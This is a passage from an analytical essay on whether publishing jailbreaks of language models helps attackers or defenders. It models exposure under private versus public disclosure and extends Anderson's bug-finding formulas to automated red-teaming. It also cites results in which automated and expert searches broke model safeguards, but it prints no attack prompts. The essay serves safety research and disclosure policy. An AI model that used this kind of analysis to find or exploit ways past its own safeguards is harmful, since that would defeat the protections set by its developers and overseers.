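A published jailbreak reaches developers and criminals at the same time. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe explain what determines which side gains more. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders more if they can use the knowledge to develop a solution and get it to everyone at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against simply copying the disclosure habits of software security, because some harmful uses of AI can't be patched the way most software flaws can.

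Much depends on the repair. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model over the next year and ten of them already know a jailbreak. If nobody reports it, those ten can use it for 365 days, for a total of 3,650 person-days of exposure.

| What the finder does | Developer repairs it in 10 days | Developer never repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Reports it privately | 100 | 3,650 |
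| Publishes it | 1,000 | 36,500 |

Publication is better than silence if the repair takes less than about 36 days, but a private report is better still if the developer acts on it. For a model with public weights, only the right-hand column applies, so publication makes things worse unless nearly all attackers already know the method. The best argument for publishing is that it may force a developer that ignores private reports to fix the flaw. But if the developer still doesn't fix it, the exposure is ten times what it would have been without publication.

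Publishing an attack prompt also reveals the mechanism behind it, which attackers can still use after developers block the prompt. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the published techniques they collected instead of copying them. They expected the original prompts to work less well, because developers patch widely circulated prompts, while the underlying mechanism carries over to new wordings.

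FAR.AI tried to get the benefits of publication without giving attackers the methods. It sent the companies an unredacted report before release and offered it on request to governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and established researchers. The public version names the models that failed but leaves out the details of the attacks. Criminals still learn which model to try first, though *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that they could find the building blocks of some of the jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching online.

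### When both sides search harder

Anderson wrote when people did most of the testing. Machines can now do much of the searching for both sides, and if both increase their effort, the advantage can shift even when the ratio of their efforts stays the same. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe describe a general pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). Greater investment in a technology by both sides may first favour the attacker and then, at high enough levels, the defender. Finding flaws in software is one of their examples.

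Anderson's own numbers produce this pattern. With $N$ flaws, an average of $m$ hours to find a particular one, and $a$ and $d$ hours of searching by the attacker and the defender, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

$$N\left(1 - e^{-a/m}\right)e^{-d/m}.$$

This assumes that the defender repairs everything it finds. Multiplying both Paddy's and Brian's hours by the same factor gives:

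| Hours compared with Anderson's example | Flaws known only to Paddy |
|---|---|
| The same | 1 |
| 10 times | 9 |
| 100 times | 37 |
| 300 times | 15 |
| 1,000 times | 0.05 |

At first, Paddy, the attacker, gains because he finds more bugs while Brian, the defender, still misses most of them. Once Brian tests for enough hours to find nearly all the bugs, Paddy has almost none left. At the last level, Brian does ten billion hours of testing a year, which is impossible for people but may be possible for machines.

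The collapse happens only because every bug is equally hard to find. Böhme and Falk's experiments with automated software testing suggest a different pattern, in which each new flaw takes several times as much computation as the one before. If there are $f$ flaws for every tenfold increase in difficulty, the formula becomes

$$f \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{a}{d}\right).$$

Now only the ratio of the two efforts matters. If $f$ is 10 and both sides search equally hard, the attacker can expect to know three flaws that the defender doesn't. If the defender searches 100 times as hard, that number falls to 0.04, and it stays there if both sides' machines speed up equally. The side with more computation therefore has the advantage, and that will usually be the developer.

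### Computation or one success

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives some support to the view that computation decides which side testing favours. A cheap automated search broke two models and failed on the other two, whose developers had each spent more than a year building layered safeguards. Timm and colleagues argue that flaws easily found this way are also easy to patch, and that a developer could scale up the same search to millions of attacks to gather training data for its safeguards. A developer that does so before launch leaves few flaws for criminals to find later with the same tool.

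Automation also speeds up repair, which only the defender needs. Sangfor's system, for example, cut the time to update a classifier from days or weeks to less than a day. A developer can also search its own model for weaknesses at full speed, without being banned or leaving evidence for an opponent to study. If attackers rely on known techniques and automation gets cheaper for everyone, the developer's position should improve.

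Other results from the past two years favour the attacker, who needs only one success. UK AISI's automated attack beat Anthropic classifiers for about $330 in fees. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used about $1 million of computing at the rental price assumed earlier, yet UK AISI's experts found jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. If flaws followed the second formula, with ten flaws for each tenfold increase in difficulty, an attacker who spent $10,000 on the same kind of search would have had about a 4% chance of finding one that OpenAI had missed.

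UK AISI did so much better because it used a different kind of search. Both formulas assume that a flaw is equally hard for both sides to find, which stops being true when one side has a new method. An expert with a different idea might need only an afternoon to find a flaw that would take OpenAI's program a million years, and running the old program with more computation would hardly change that. When Davies gave his talk, his team had broken every model it had tried.

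However, these attackers had inside information or accounts exempt from bans, so a criminal would face higher costs and might not finish. UK AISI also reported its findings, so the developer benefited from the new method in both cases.

More computation therefore seems to favour developers against attackers who recombine known techniques, but whoever has a new idea first still has the advantage. More computation could also change who finds new ideas first, if AI systems become good at inventing attacks as well as varying known ones. This would help developers only if they ran such systems as early and as extensively as attackers did, and if the repair for each discovered attack was broad enough to block the next few.

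A useful experiment would set an automated attacker against a developer that repaired its safeguards after every successful attack, and record how long each new jailbreak took to find. If the times kept rising, that would suggest that jailbreaks fall into a limited number of families, while steady times would suggest that Anderson was right. UK AISI's rounds against GPT-5.6 would come close to this experiment, though with human attackers, if the hours spent on each round were public.
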